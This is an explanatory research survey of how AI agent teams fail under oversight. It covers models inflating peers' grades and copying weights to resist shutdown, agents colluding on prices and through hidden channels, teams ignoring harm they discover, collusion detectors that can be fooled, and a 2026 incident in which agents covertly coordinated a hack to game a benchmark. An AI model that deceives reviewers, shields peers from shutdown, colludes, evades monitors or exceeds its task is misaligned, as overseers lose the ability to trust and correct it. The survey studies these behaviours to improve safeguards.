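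That reply shows a problem for oversight, because an inflated score misleads the operator whatever its cause. The cause still matters for predicting how a reviewer would respond to a saboteur. A model loyal to other AIs might protect the saboteur, while a model that dislikes destroying things might report the sabotage and object only to the shutdown.

Parts of the setup could have encouraged caution. The instructions told models that they couldn't ask for clarification and should keep working until they had nothing left to do. A human employee told to wipe a server holding something valuable might first ask whether there was a backup. In the version where the model had to clear the disk, no rule prohibited making a copy, so copying the weights looks more like caution than defiance. The version where it had to move files between servers was stricter, because its rules excluded older files,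 including the weights.

The follow-up includes controls for several of these objections. The researchers replaced the fictional company name with real ones, removed the instruction to keep working, added explicit orders such as "do not inflate grades", and used peers from other model families. They also compared the weights with a customer database to check whether models would rescue any valuable file. In the paper's full title, models resist "in defiance of user instructions".

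The researchers also reproduced the behaviour in two commercial programs for running agents, using servers that the agents could really log into. In 16 runs, an agent found that the supposed weights file was almost all zeros, and in two of those it also found the script that disguised this. They saw no major change in behaviour as a result, which is some evidence that the models were not just playing along with a test, but most of the agents never found such a clue.

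Kahn also describes a dispute about prompts. Google DeepMind had found that models tried to preserve themselves mostly when their prompts stressed the importance of the goal, and almost stopped when that language was removed. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, said her team's prompts contained no such language.

Other researchers have since rerun the tests on five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected friendlier peers more, although Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models they tried protected the human about as much as the AI.

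That result makes loyalty between AIs an unlikely explanation. It fits better with one explanation the Berkeley team lists, which is that safety training gives models too broad an idea of harm. Such a model might be unwilling to get any colleague removed, even one that deserved it.

### What makes a reviewer lenient

Knowing the consequences of a verdict can make a reviewer more lenient, even when it has no history with the agent it is judging. *Context Over Content* (2026) tested three models that judged whether responses were safe, and told them what would follow from their verdicts. In 58 of 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or did not change. When they became more lenient, they typically flagged about a sixth fewer unsafe responses, so a judge that had flagged 60% of them would then flag about 50%.

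An operator can reduce this effect by leaving the consequences out of the reviewer's instructions and having someone else decide what to do about a fault. A coder on the sepsis project could check whether a module keeps every patient's record without being told what happens to the module's author if records are missing. The coder might still work out the consequences from other files. In the Berkeley tests, the models learned about the shutdown rule from a company policy document.

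Sharing a model with the teammate under review seems to matter less. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models missed more risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared in the conversation as something they had just done. Simply telling a model that the action came from the same model did not have this effect. A coder normally receives a teammate's work as a file or a message, so this bias is a greater danger when an agent reviews its own code.

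### Prices that match without a message

In Anthropic's pricing game, agents colluded both with and without messages. Three to eight agents sold a product that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competing sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to the wholesale cost.

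When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. Anyone who could read the channel would have had clear evidence of collusion. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public list.

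Prices can stay high without the sellers communicating. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for the product and charge 15, and 300 customers buy it each round. Each seller earns 500 a round. One that undercuts the others by a penny earns almost 1,500 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their price to 10, nobody earns anything afterwards. After three rounds, the undercutter has earned about as much as if it had kept its price at 15, and from the fourth round it is worse off. With eight sellers, its advantage lasts until the eighth round. Sellers that expect the game to last long enough can work out from the public prices alone that undercutting would leave them worse off.

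Matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers competing hard would also match, at a price of about 10. A price that stays well above cost would be evidence of collusion. Anthropic describes the silent price matching as collusion but doesn't report the price levels.

Coding agents that review one another's work could start trading approvals if each learned that approving a colleague's module usually led the colleague to approve its own. Their messages would look like ordinary approvals, so even an accurate, tamper-evident log would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the operator would need to know what honest reviewers would have done. One way is to slip modules with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers approve.

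The sellers had a reason to coordinate, because it made each of them richer. A coder gains nothing when a teammate drops patients' records, unless its instructions reward something like finishing quickly. Similar agents don't always cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players do best as a group by cooperating, but each can gain by betraying the other. Although the agents could talk, they adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which hurt them all.

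### Detectors tested on agents that refuse to collude

Agents' activations might reveal collusion even when it leaves no message to read. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of simulated group decisions in which some members secretly collude. The paper's detector measures how far each agent's activations point in a direction that separates colluders from honest agents, then combines these measurements into a group score. In the main tests, the detector distinguished colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly.

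*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) studies what such detectors respond to. In its main task, three to eight agents running on Qwen3-14B discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options, only one of which the evidence supports. In 1,000 of these discussions, some members (the colluders) are secretly told to steer the group towards the other option (the target) without anyone noticing. When there are two or more colluders, they also share a private channel. All the colluders voted for the target in 41% of these 1,000 discussions.

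For comparison, Mohsin and Rahman added groups that resemble colluders but aren't:

- Refusers receive the same brief and private invitation, plus a note that they have decided not to go along. They decline in private.
- Honest coordinators have a private channel and an extra instruction, but an honest purpose.
- Open advocates state a preference for the target publicly.
- Groups under cost pressure receive a public message that favours the target.

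Many of the results use AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random colluder (or colluding group) than to a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

The first pitfall is scoring a discussion after the vote. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if every colluder voted for the target, which honest agents rarely do. A rule that flags any group with a vote for the target therefore reaches an AUROC of 0.990 by detecting only the result, and it catches nothing before the vote. Language models that judged the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it. NARCBench's main tests also score groups after the vote, so its near-perfect results may partly reflect the outcome.

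The second pitfall is to test a detector only on colluders that were told to collude and honest agents that weren't. The detector can then score well by recognising the instruction, even if it can't tell which agents obey it. When Mohsin and Rahman trained the NARCBench detector on their own data, its AUROC for separating colluders from agents that refused the instruction was 0.46, no better than guessing.

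They found the same problem with AcMAS, the detector that compares an agent's activations with a normal profile. Its code isn't public, so they rebuilt the detector. The table shows how many agents of each type their version flagged.

| Agent | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Colluder | 88% |
| Refuser | 85% |
| Honest coordinator | 76% |
| Agent with no extra instruction | 19% |

AcMAS's published detection rate of 92% to 95% may therefore mostly measure exposure to malicious instructions. Mohsin and Rahman used a different task and their own version of the detector, so their results don't settle how the original would do on the attacks it was designed for. If the original also responds to exposure, and there are twice as many refusers as colluders (roughly the ratio of failed to successful attacks in the AgentDojo runs), only about a third of its flags on these two groups would be correct.

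A new detector trained with refusers among the honest examples separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the brief and the private messages from the text the model was reading. With the same material removed, it was between 0.75 and 0.80 on a code review task and with two larger models. The detector also flagged 59% of the attempts in which the colluders never acted on their brief.

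The third pitfall is to conclude that monitors that read messages read them badly because another detector does better. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a reader that knew which option each member had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. They call this a ceiling for any monitor of the public discussion, but some of these monitors do better in their own results. The table compares detectors before the vote.

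| Detector | Evidence | Attempts caught at a 1% false alarm rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' stated positions | Public messages | 5% | 0.68 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B as judge | Public messages | 25% | 0.67 |
| NARCBench method, retrained | Activations | 6% | 0.78 |
| Detector trained with refusers | Activations | 86% | 0.99 |
| Detector trained on agents' own choices | Activations | 45% | 0.91 |

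The classifier and the judge may have picked up on tone or hedging, but they still missed at least three quarters of the attempts, and an honest committee member sees the same public messages. The attempts without a public argument for the target were also less dangerous, making up only 19% of the successful ones.

The last detector in the table comes from a test in which every agent received the brief but could decide whether to follow it. The detector was trained to separate agents that joined from those that refused, so it could not use the presence of the brief to tell them apart. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 when the researchers removed the brief. At its 45% detection rate, about 31% of its flags would be correct if one discussion in a hundred involved collusion.

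A detector that recognises instructions is still useful when an attacker has planted an instruction the operator can't see. It may also detect some goals that no prompt contains. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents to push the unsupported option, which put the goal in their weights. The detector trained with refusers ranked these agents above honest ones almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold it flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. The detector trained on free choices flagged none of the honest groups, but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal.

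### Would a teammate shield a saboteur?

None of these experiments put an honest agent in a team with a saboteur and measured whether the honest agent would hide the sabotage to save its teammate. The peers in the Berkeley tests were mostly poor performers or files on an old server. In the closest case, the model graded a peer whose answers the company's rules treated as harmful. Those answers were harmless material about the colour red, so the model had no reason of its own to object to them. A reviewer that grades such answers leniently might still report code that endangers patients.

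The evidence for leniency is strongest when the reviewer knows that a bad report will get a colleague shut down. Several models then gave false assessments or interfered with the shutdown, though nobody had asked them to. An operator who automatically shuts down every agent that a teammate accuses would create this situation. Song's warning that a monitor may fail to flag a peer's failures is therefore reasonable, even if the models have no loyalty to each other.

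There is less evidence that an honest agent would join a saboteur. In the test where agents could choose whether to collude, 24% refused and 29% both agreed in private and voted for the target. The rest either agreed or voted for the target, but not both. That level of collusion is worrying, but the agents ran on a fairly small model and received the brief in their system prompt. A saboteur would normally have to recruit its teammates through ordinary messages, which carry less authority.

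Collusion can also arise without an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman cite a case in which agents that reviewed each other's work colluded and discussed it openly in their channel. The detector trained with refusers did no better than chance on these conversations, while a simple classifier based on the words reached an AUROC of 0.89. Agents that start to collude on their own may therefore be easy to catch if someone reads their messages.

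In other experiments, agents readily acted against each other. In the PeerGuard tests, two copies with the same backdoor exposed each other's wrong answers, and the three Claude agents on one server quickly began sabotaging their peers. No agent in either test was told that its report would end another agent's existence. To test shielding directly, researchers could plant the same sabotage in two teams, tell only one that the culprit would be shut down, and compare how often teammates reported it.

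## Teams that see a problem and leave it

An agent can fail to report a teammate's sabotage even when it isn't trying to protect anyone. It may notice the problem but assume that another agent will deal with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it helps explain the bystander effect, in which people who see something bad happen each leave it to the others to step in.

The most detailed evidence comes from the sepsis project. Its teams contained no saboteur, and neither did most of the other teams described here, so the evidence on subversion is indirect. The harm these agents left uncorrected came from honest work under conflicting goals. Sabotage would probably be harder to notice, because a saboteur would hide it, but an agent that did notice might report deliberate harm more readily than a colleague's bad compromise.

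Even an agent that works alone can recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked whether they should stop, agents that reason before acting said yes on 90% to 97% of harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of matching harmless ones. They often carried out the harmful action anyway. Asking the question first reduced harmful actions by only 11.5 percentage points.

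### Two goals that conflict

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the sepsis job to single agents as well as to the nine-agent teams, all running on Claude models. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both the safety target and the budget. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them means treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The budget allows only 14 treatments, so at least half of the sepsis patients would go untreated.

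The second task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90, of which 45 were misinformation. The targets were at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. A full list of 50 could meet neither target, because only 45 articles were genuine and the 50 most popular together had 4.3 million views. The safety score for this task was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

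The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of single agents running on the same model.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |

A gap of 59 points means about 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients went untreated. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

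### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out where the teams went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent in the run had done three things:

- **Tested:** it ran the assembled program on real data and looked at the results.
- **Discovered:** it saw the program fail patients, for example by missing 25 of 28 sepsis cases.
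- **Tried to fix:** it changed the code in response, or asked a colleague to change it.

Each "yes" needed a quotation from the transcript.

Mythos Preview teams tested less often than single agents and discovered harm less often. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it.

The researchers then used a regression on 1,054 runs from all five models to check how much of the safety gap these behaviours could explain. They first compared single agents with teams, controlling only for the model, and then also controlled for each behaviour in turn.

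| The comparison allows for | Single agents' advantage |
|---|---|
| Model | 24.1 points |
| Model and testing | 18.4 |
| Model, testing and discovery | 16.8 |
| Model, testing, discovery and fixing | 3.9 |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the advantage ((24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 = 0.84). The last step produces the largest drop, but the share credited to each behaviour depends on the order in which the researchers added them.

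The full regression also gives a separate estimate for each behaviour. With T, D and F equal to 1 if any agent tested, discovered harm or tried to fix it, and 0 otherwise, they change the predicted safety score by

9.6T − 17.6D + 35.8F points.

Noticing harm was associated with a better result only when an agent acted on it. Runs in which agents discovered harm and left it scored 17.6 points lower than similar runs with no discovery, presumably because agents have more harm to discover in bad programs. Runs in which an agent also tried to fix the problem scored 18.2 points higher than runs with no discovery.

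These figures don't prove that the behaviours caused the difference. The researchers assigned the team structures at random, but the agents decided whether to test or fix anything. A cautious agent might both test more and write a safer program in the first place, so testing could be associated with safer programs even if it didn't make them safer. Sonnet also had each run's final result when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced its judgements despite the rule about quotations.

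On the news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agents' advantage, and even that could be due to chance. Teams rarely had to decide whether to act, because they discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task. No ordinary Mythos Preview team discovered any. Safety scores were also already fairly high, and depended more on which model the team used. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

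Another possible cause is that a team loses a safeguard when it divides up the work, without any agent seeing harm and ignoring it. An earlier study of the same task, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compared the programs that single agents and teams wrote with Opus 4.1. Single agents mostly combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always relied on the language model alone.

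### Making one agent responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to make teams behave more like single agents. The table shows how many points each added to an ordinary team's average safety score on the sepsis task, with a single agent for comparison.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
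| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | −3 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +6 | +11 | −1 | +11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | 0 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| All five | +24 | +13 | +15 | +26 | +32 |

A group chat almost closed the gap for Mythos Preview but did not narrow it for Opus 4.6. Peer review was unreliable on both tasks. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager, then repeated all three with instructions to check the safety of the whole system.

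The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and gave it authority to change any file, whoever had written it. This added 26 points on average.

Permission to change other agents' code can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw, in any module. This gave every coder much the same authority as the lead, but it didn't close the gap. Giving the job to a single agent seems to have been what mattered. Requiring coders to refer safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap either, perhaps because coders that never test the whole program find nothing to refer.

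This resembles a result in the theory of group decisions. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river where the fish die only if both pollute. If both do, each could have saved the fish by stopping, so both are responsible. A decision procedure avoids diffusion of responsibility if it can never leave two agents responsible for the same outcome. Having a safety lead moves a team toward such a procedure, but the theory doesn't fit the team exactly. It concerns who could have prevented the harm, and that still includes the other seven coders, because they could edit any file. Srinivasan and colleagues instead measured whether those coders did anything.

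The safety document worked differently. The manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and every coder received a copy. This barely changed how often teams tested the program or discovered harm, and the researchers infer that it instead made coders more cautious within their own modules. That difference may be why the document and the lead worked best together, with an average gain of 32 points.

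Some of these gains may reflect excessive caution. For example, a program that treats everyone for sepsis catches every case, but at $4,000 per patient. With both remedies, Mythos Preview teams scored 25 points higher than a single agent, so they went well past the single agent's compromise between safety and cost.

The lead also helped much less on the news recommender, where it added only 1.5 points on average, which could be due to chance. The lead and document together added 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 for a single agent. This result is consistent with the weaker link on that task, since a remedy for diffusion of responsibility should help less where diffusion explains less of the problem.

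A separate safety role has also helped in simulated household tasks. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), one model watched for hazards and passed its findings to another that planned a robot's actions. With Qwen 3 VL 32B, the robot dealt with 71.1% of hazards from misused appliances, up from 0.7%. But across all hazards in one set of tests, the system identified 57% and dealt with only 33%. Unlike the safety lead, the watcher had no authority to act, so it depended on the planner to respond.

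### Colleagues who raise concerns

Speaking up also helps only if a teammate listens. Shen and colleagues studied this in a simulated consulting firm, where agents with different jobs emailed one another and one of them wrote the final proposal. The ten assignments were based on real enforcement actions by US agencies. In one, a bank wanted to increase its lending profits, and its data showed that it earned the most from poorer customers and some minority groups, who often refinanced or paid late fees.

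A single Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them loans designed to be refinanced. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the team added paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators, which protected the bank but did nothing for the borrowers.

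In other cases the objection disappeared. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then left those colleagues out of later messages. Agents that refused to take part also dropped out of the conversation, so the agent writing the proposal heard mostly from agents that had continued. A coder that warned its colleagues about a saboteur could be cut off in the same way, and the saboteur would have a reason to encourage this.

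Refusals by single agents explain only part of the difference. Teams scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale, and still scored 2.27 points lower when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also judged the teams' work less ethical.

Agents in the software teams deferred to each other too readily. One coder on the news recommender wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then approve the code. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, because each assumes someone else is checking.

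The gap between teams and single agents depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting firm and on the sepsis task but stayed the same on the news recommender. There was no overall gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. That isn't entirely reassuring, since GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

One side experiment came closer to testing subversion. The researchers built 90 versions of the consulting firm and told a varying share of the agents to ignore ethics. Adding even a few such agents to an honest team made its proposals less ethical. In these teams, honest agents often recognised the problem but only added cautious wording to the proposal, though they could have tried to block it. The researchers didn't measure how often honest agents identified the colleagues responsible, and the agents told to ignore ethics had no need to hide.

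Pressure from colleagues can also lead an agent to give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that other AI auditors had agreed on an answer that was always wrong. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on tasks based on software problems fell from 100% to 23%. In one condition, a model's reasoning was valid 68% of the time but its final answer was right only 23% of the time. The auditors didn't exist, so the models were responding only to a description of a consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in, which suggests that some models resist this pressure much better than others.

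### What makes an agent report misconduct

A coder whose manager ignores it could go outside the team, for instance to the human operator or a regulator. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested when agents do this without being asked. It gave them ordinary tasks that contained evidence of staged misconduct, and counted a case as whistleblowing if the agent told someone outside the conversation without the user's knowledge. The rate varied widely between model families, and three changes to the setup affected it:

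- A system prompt that encouraged the agent to act morally made whistleblowing much more common.
- A more complex task made it less common.
- More tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent other obvious things to do, also made it less common.

A coder on the sepsis team is in the position where a report is least likely, because it has a demanding task, plenty of tools and a detailed assignment from its manager. An operator could encourage reports by changing the system prompt, but might also get more false ones, which do more damage when they go to a regulator than to a teammate. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that agents should nevertheless be able to blow the whistle, and that the systems they work in should allow it.

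Reports within a team may be easier to get. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in teams with a peer that cheated. This is closer to subversion than a difficult compromise over costs is. About 30% of the agents mentioned the cheating in their final report, and telling them to expect an auditor made no clear difference (31% compared with 29%). The rate varied widely by model. The cheating was mentioned in 90% to 97% of Claude Opus's reports, 87% of Claude Sonnet's, and 0% to 20% of the other models'.

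The high rates for Claude seem to conflict with the sepsis results, where all the agents were Claude models. This may be because cheating is obviously wrong, while the sepsis program's failures followed from a budget the user had set. A final report also gives an agent an easy chance to mention a problem after its own work is finished.

An agent may refuse to take part in wrongdoing and still not report it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents using rewards for the whole group. At every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents acting as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report, but they were much less consistent about reporting problems to humans. The researchers suggest that training may not reward such reports, but they didn't test this. On a team with a saboteur, refusal protects only the part of the work that the honest agent controls.

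The same model can respond so differently to the same scenario that one run is a poor guide to the next. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional company founder who was hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it sent investors a misleading notice and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the company's lawyer, and warned investors after the founder had ordered it to stop.

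### If the safety lead is the saboteur

A safety lead could limit sabotage without deciding who was responsible. If one coder's module silently dropped patients, the lead would see missed cases when it tested the whole program, and could repair the module without accusing anyone. But any saboteur would remain on the team and could try again.

The same authority would make a subverted lead far more dangerous than a subverted coder. The lead could change every module, and its colleagues would expect it to. It could also falsely report that it had tested the program. The other coders would have less reason to run their own tests, since safety would be the lead's job.

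Suppose the lead of a team of eight coders catches 80% of sabotage by the other seven and none of its own. If one of the eight is subverted at random, the team catches 70% of sabotage (7/8 × 80%). An attacker who can choose which coder to subvert will choose the lead, and the team may then catch none. Nobody has measured these rates, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only honest leads.

Because the manager appoints the safety lead and writes the safety document, a subverted manager could choose an accomplice or set a standard so low that the sabotaged program passed. In their consulting tests, Srinivasan and colleagues instead used an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's. Similarly, the operator of a coding team could appoint the safety lead instead of leaving it to the manager, so that an attacker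 who subverted the manager wouldn't also control the lead.

A second lead might catch sabotage by the first, but each could leave the testing to the other, which is the problem a single lead was meant to solve. The second might also defer to the first. Shehata and Li found that changing the order in which they listed two auditors raised a model's accuracy from 37% to 61%, and that a prestigious auditor had more influence when it was listed first. Giving the two leads different jobs might help. For example, one could change the code while the other only tests it and reports to a human.

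Ordinary software, rather than an agent, could run the most important test. After the lead's last edit, it would run the finished program on the records of patients whose diagnoses are known, count the missed cases and block the release if there were too many. The operator would have to keep the records and the test where no agent could change them. A subverted lead could still copy passwords or plant a fault that the test records didn't trigger, but it couldn't get the program released by declaring it safe if the program missed too many ordinary cases.

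## Agents that joined in: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As of 26 August 2026, there was no public evidence that any of them had told a human.

Two accounts came out that day. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning.

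Each agent had its own task and OpenAI meant to keep them apart, so they weren't a team in the usual sense. They were subverted only in the sense that they worked against the purposes of the company running them, not because an outsider had turned them. But every agent that found the shared message board could read what the others were doing, so it was in the position of a teammate who sees misconduct.

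OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise posted a request for help, and others soon answered. They worked out how to produce the codes without solving the exercises, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program, but gained nothing because it made no such check.

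### Who joined, and why

Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time of the attack joined in, some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it was "outside intended scope" and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Most agents gave reasons for joining other than the one in that quotation, which suggests that they copied each other. The investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and record every motive each one expressed. The table shows five of the seven categories.

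| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly all of them therefore expected to get something for themselves. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and an agent's reasoning may not mention the peers it is following.

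### Refusals without reports

A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others were doing and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." But this reasoning was private, so it didn't warn anyone.

Objections could work when agents raised them openly. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that objected was probably taking part in the attack too, so it was limiting the methods used in the attack rather than opposing it.

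OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. This is the only public evidence that any agent tried to stop the others. OpenAI doesn't say how many agents did this or whether they succeeded. The message it quotes shows only an agent declining to take part.

Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to alert a human or thought about it. They found between three and six that considered it, at most 0.5% of the agents on the board, and none that went ahead. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task. Another noticed a serious breach, thought "We can notify? No user," and didn't look for another way to report it. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One of these saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but its warning went to the same group that was carrying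 out the attack.

One weakness of the count is that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the searching, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out. This is a practical reason to use a monitor from another model family. However, a report would have been harder to miss than a passing thought, because someone would have received it.

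People at OpenAI also saw warning signs and let the work continue. In late May, an internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert led staff to agents using shared software as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July didn't know about the board. The published accounts don't establish why the earlier warnings weren't escalated, though diffusion of responsibility could explain some of this.

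### Conditions that favoured joining in

The 90% figure shouldn't be applied to an ordinary coding team. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also didn't run the systems it usually uses to monitor agents' reasoning on these tests. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

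OpenAI later tested how often its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and surrounding software used in its products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident. The post doesn't include a false alarm rate.

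The agents on the board were also a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. Those that did were usually stuck and already looking for a way to cheat. Of the exercises discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An agent with a solvable exercise and no interest in cheating might have reacted very differently to the same messages, but few such agents saw them.

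### Does one agent's misconduct spread to others?

Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that the incident shows how strongly misbehaviour can be correlated across agents. When one copy of a model misbehaves in a particular situation, other copies are likely to do the same, either because they influence each other or because they all encounter the same thing in their environment. A large group could therefore start misbehaving suddenly, even if no agent had a lasting hidden goal. Tests that look for such a goal in one agent at a time would miss this danger.

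Anderson acknowledges that the strength of this effect is unclear, since agents already inclined to cheat may have used their peers' behaviour as an excuse. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a method that worked, but this timing doesn't show why. The agents may have become more willing to attack because others were attacking, or they may have been willing all along and joined once they knew how.

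The incident also can't show how correlated the agents' choices were, because nearly all of them used one board. Suppose researchers set up many separate boards with nine agents each, and 90% of all the agents join an attack. About 61% of the boards will have at least one agent that stays out if the agents decide independently (1 − 0.9⁹), but only 10% will if all the agents on each board do the same thing. An operator therefore can't work out from the overall rate of joining how likely it is that at least one team member will object.

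An experiment could separate the explanations by giving agents the same impossible task and randomly varying what they find on the board:

- nothing;
- a working method of attack, with no sign that anyone has used it;
- the same method, with messages from peers that are using it.

If more agents attack in the third group than in the second, their peers' conduct itself influences them. If the second and third groups attack equally often, but more often than the first, the board mainly spreads know-how. If all three attack equally often, the shared model and task are the more likely cause. Repeating the experiment with solvable tasks would show whether agents can also be led to attack when they weren't already looking for a way to cheat.

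### Did training teach the agents to defer?

OpenAI trains some of its models to work in groups, where one agent, the orchestrator, hands out tasks to others. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that this training played an important part in making agents defer to one another. In its own post, OpenAI makes the slightly different claim that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. It adds that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

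In one possible case of deference, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, reasoning that its user had not asked for this. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

When asked, several agents agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own exercises, so that others could learn from the results. One reasoned, "We should obey collective." But many of these agents believed the scoring program would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

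One agent also gained considerable influence after it was handed the work of the agent that had started the board. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to it.

However, the agents did not always defer to each other. They ignored requests to pause, overwrote each other's work and sometimes refused to risk their own tasks. Only a quarter of the 100 joiners in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Many of the others may have cooperated for mutual benefit. Wallace, an OpenAI researcher quoted by SC Media, said that agents with different tasks reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole".

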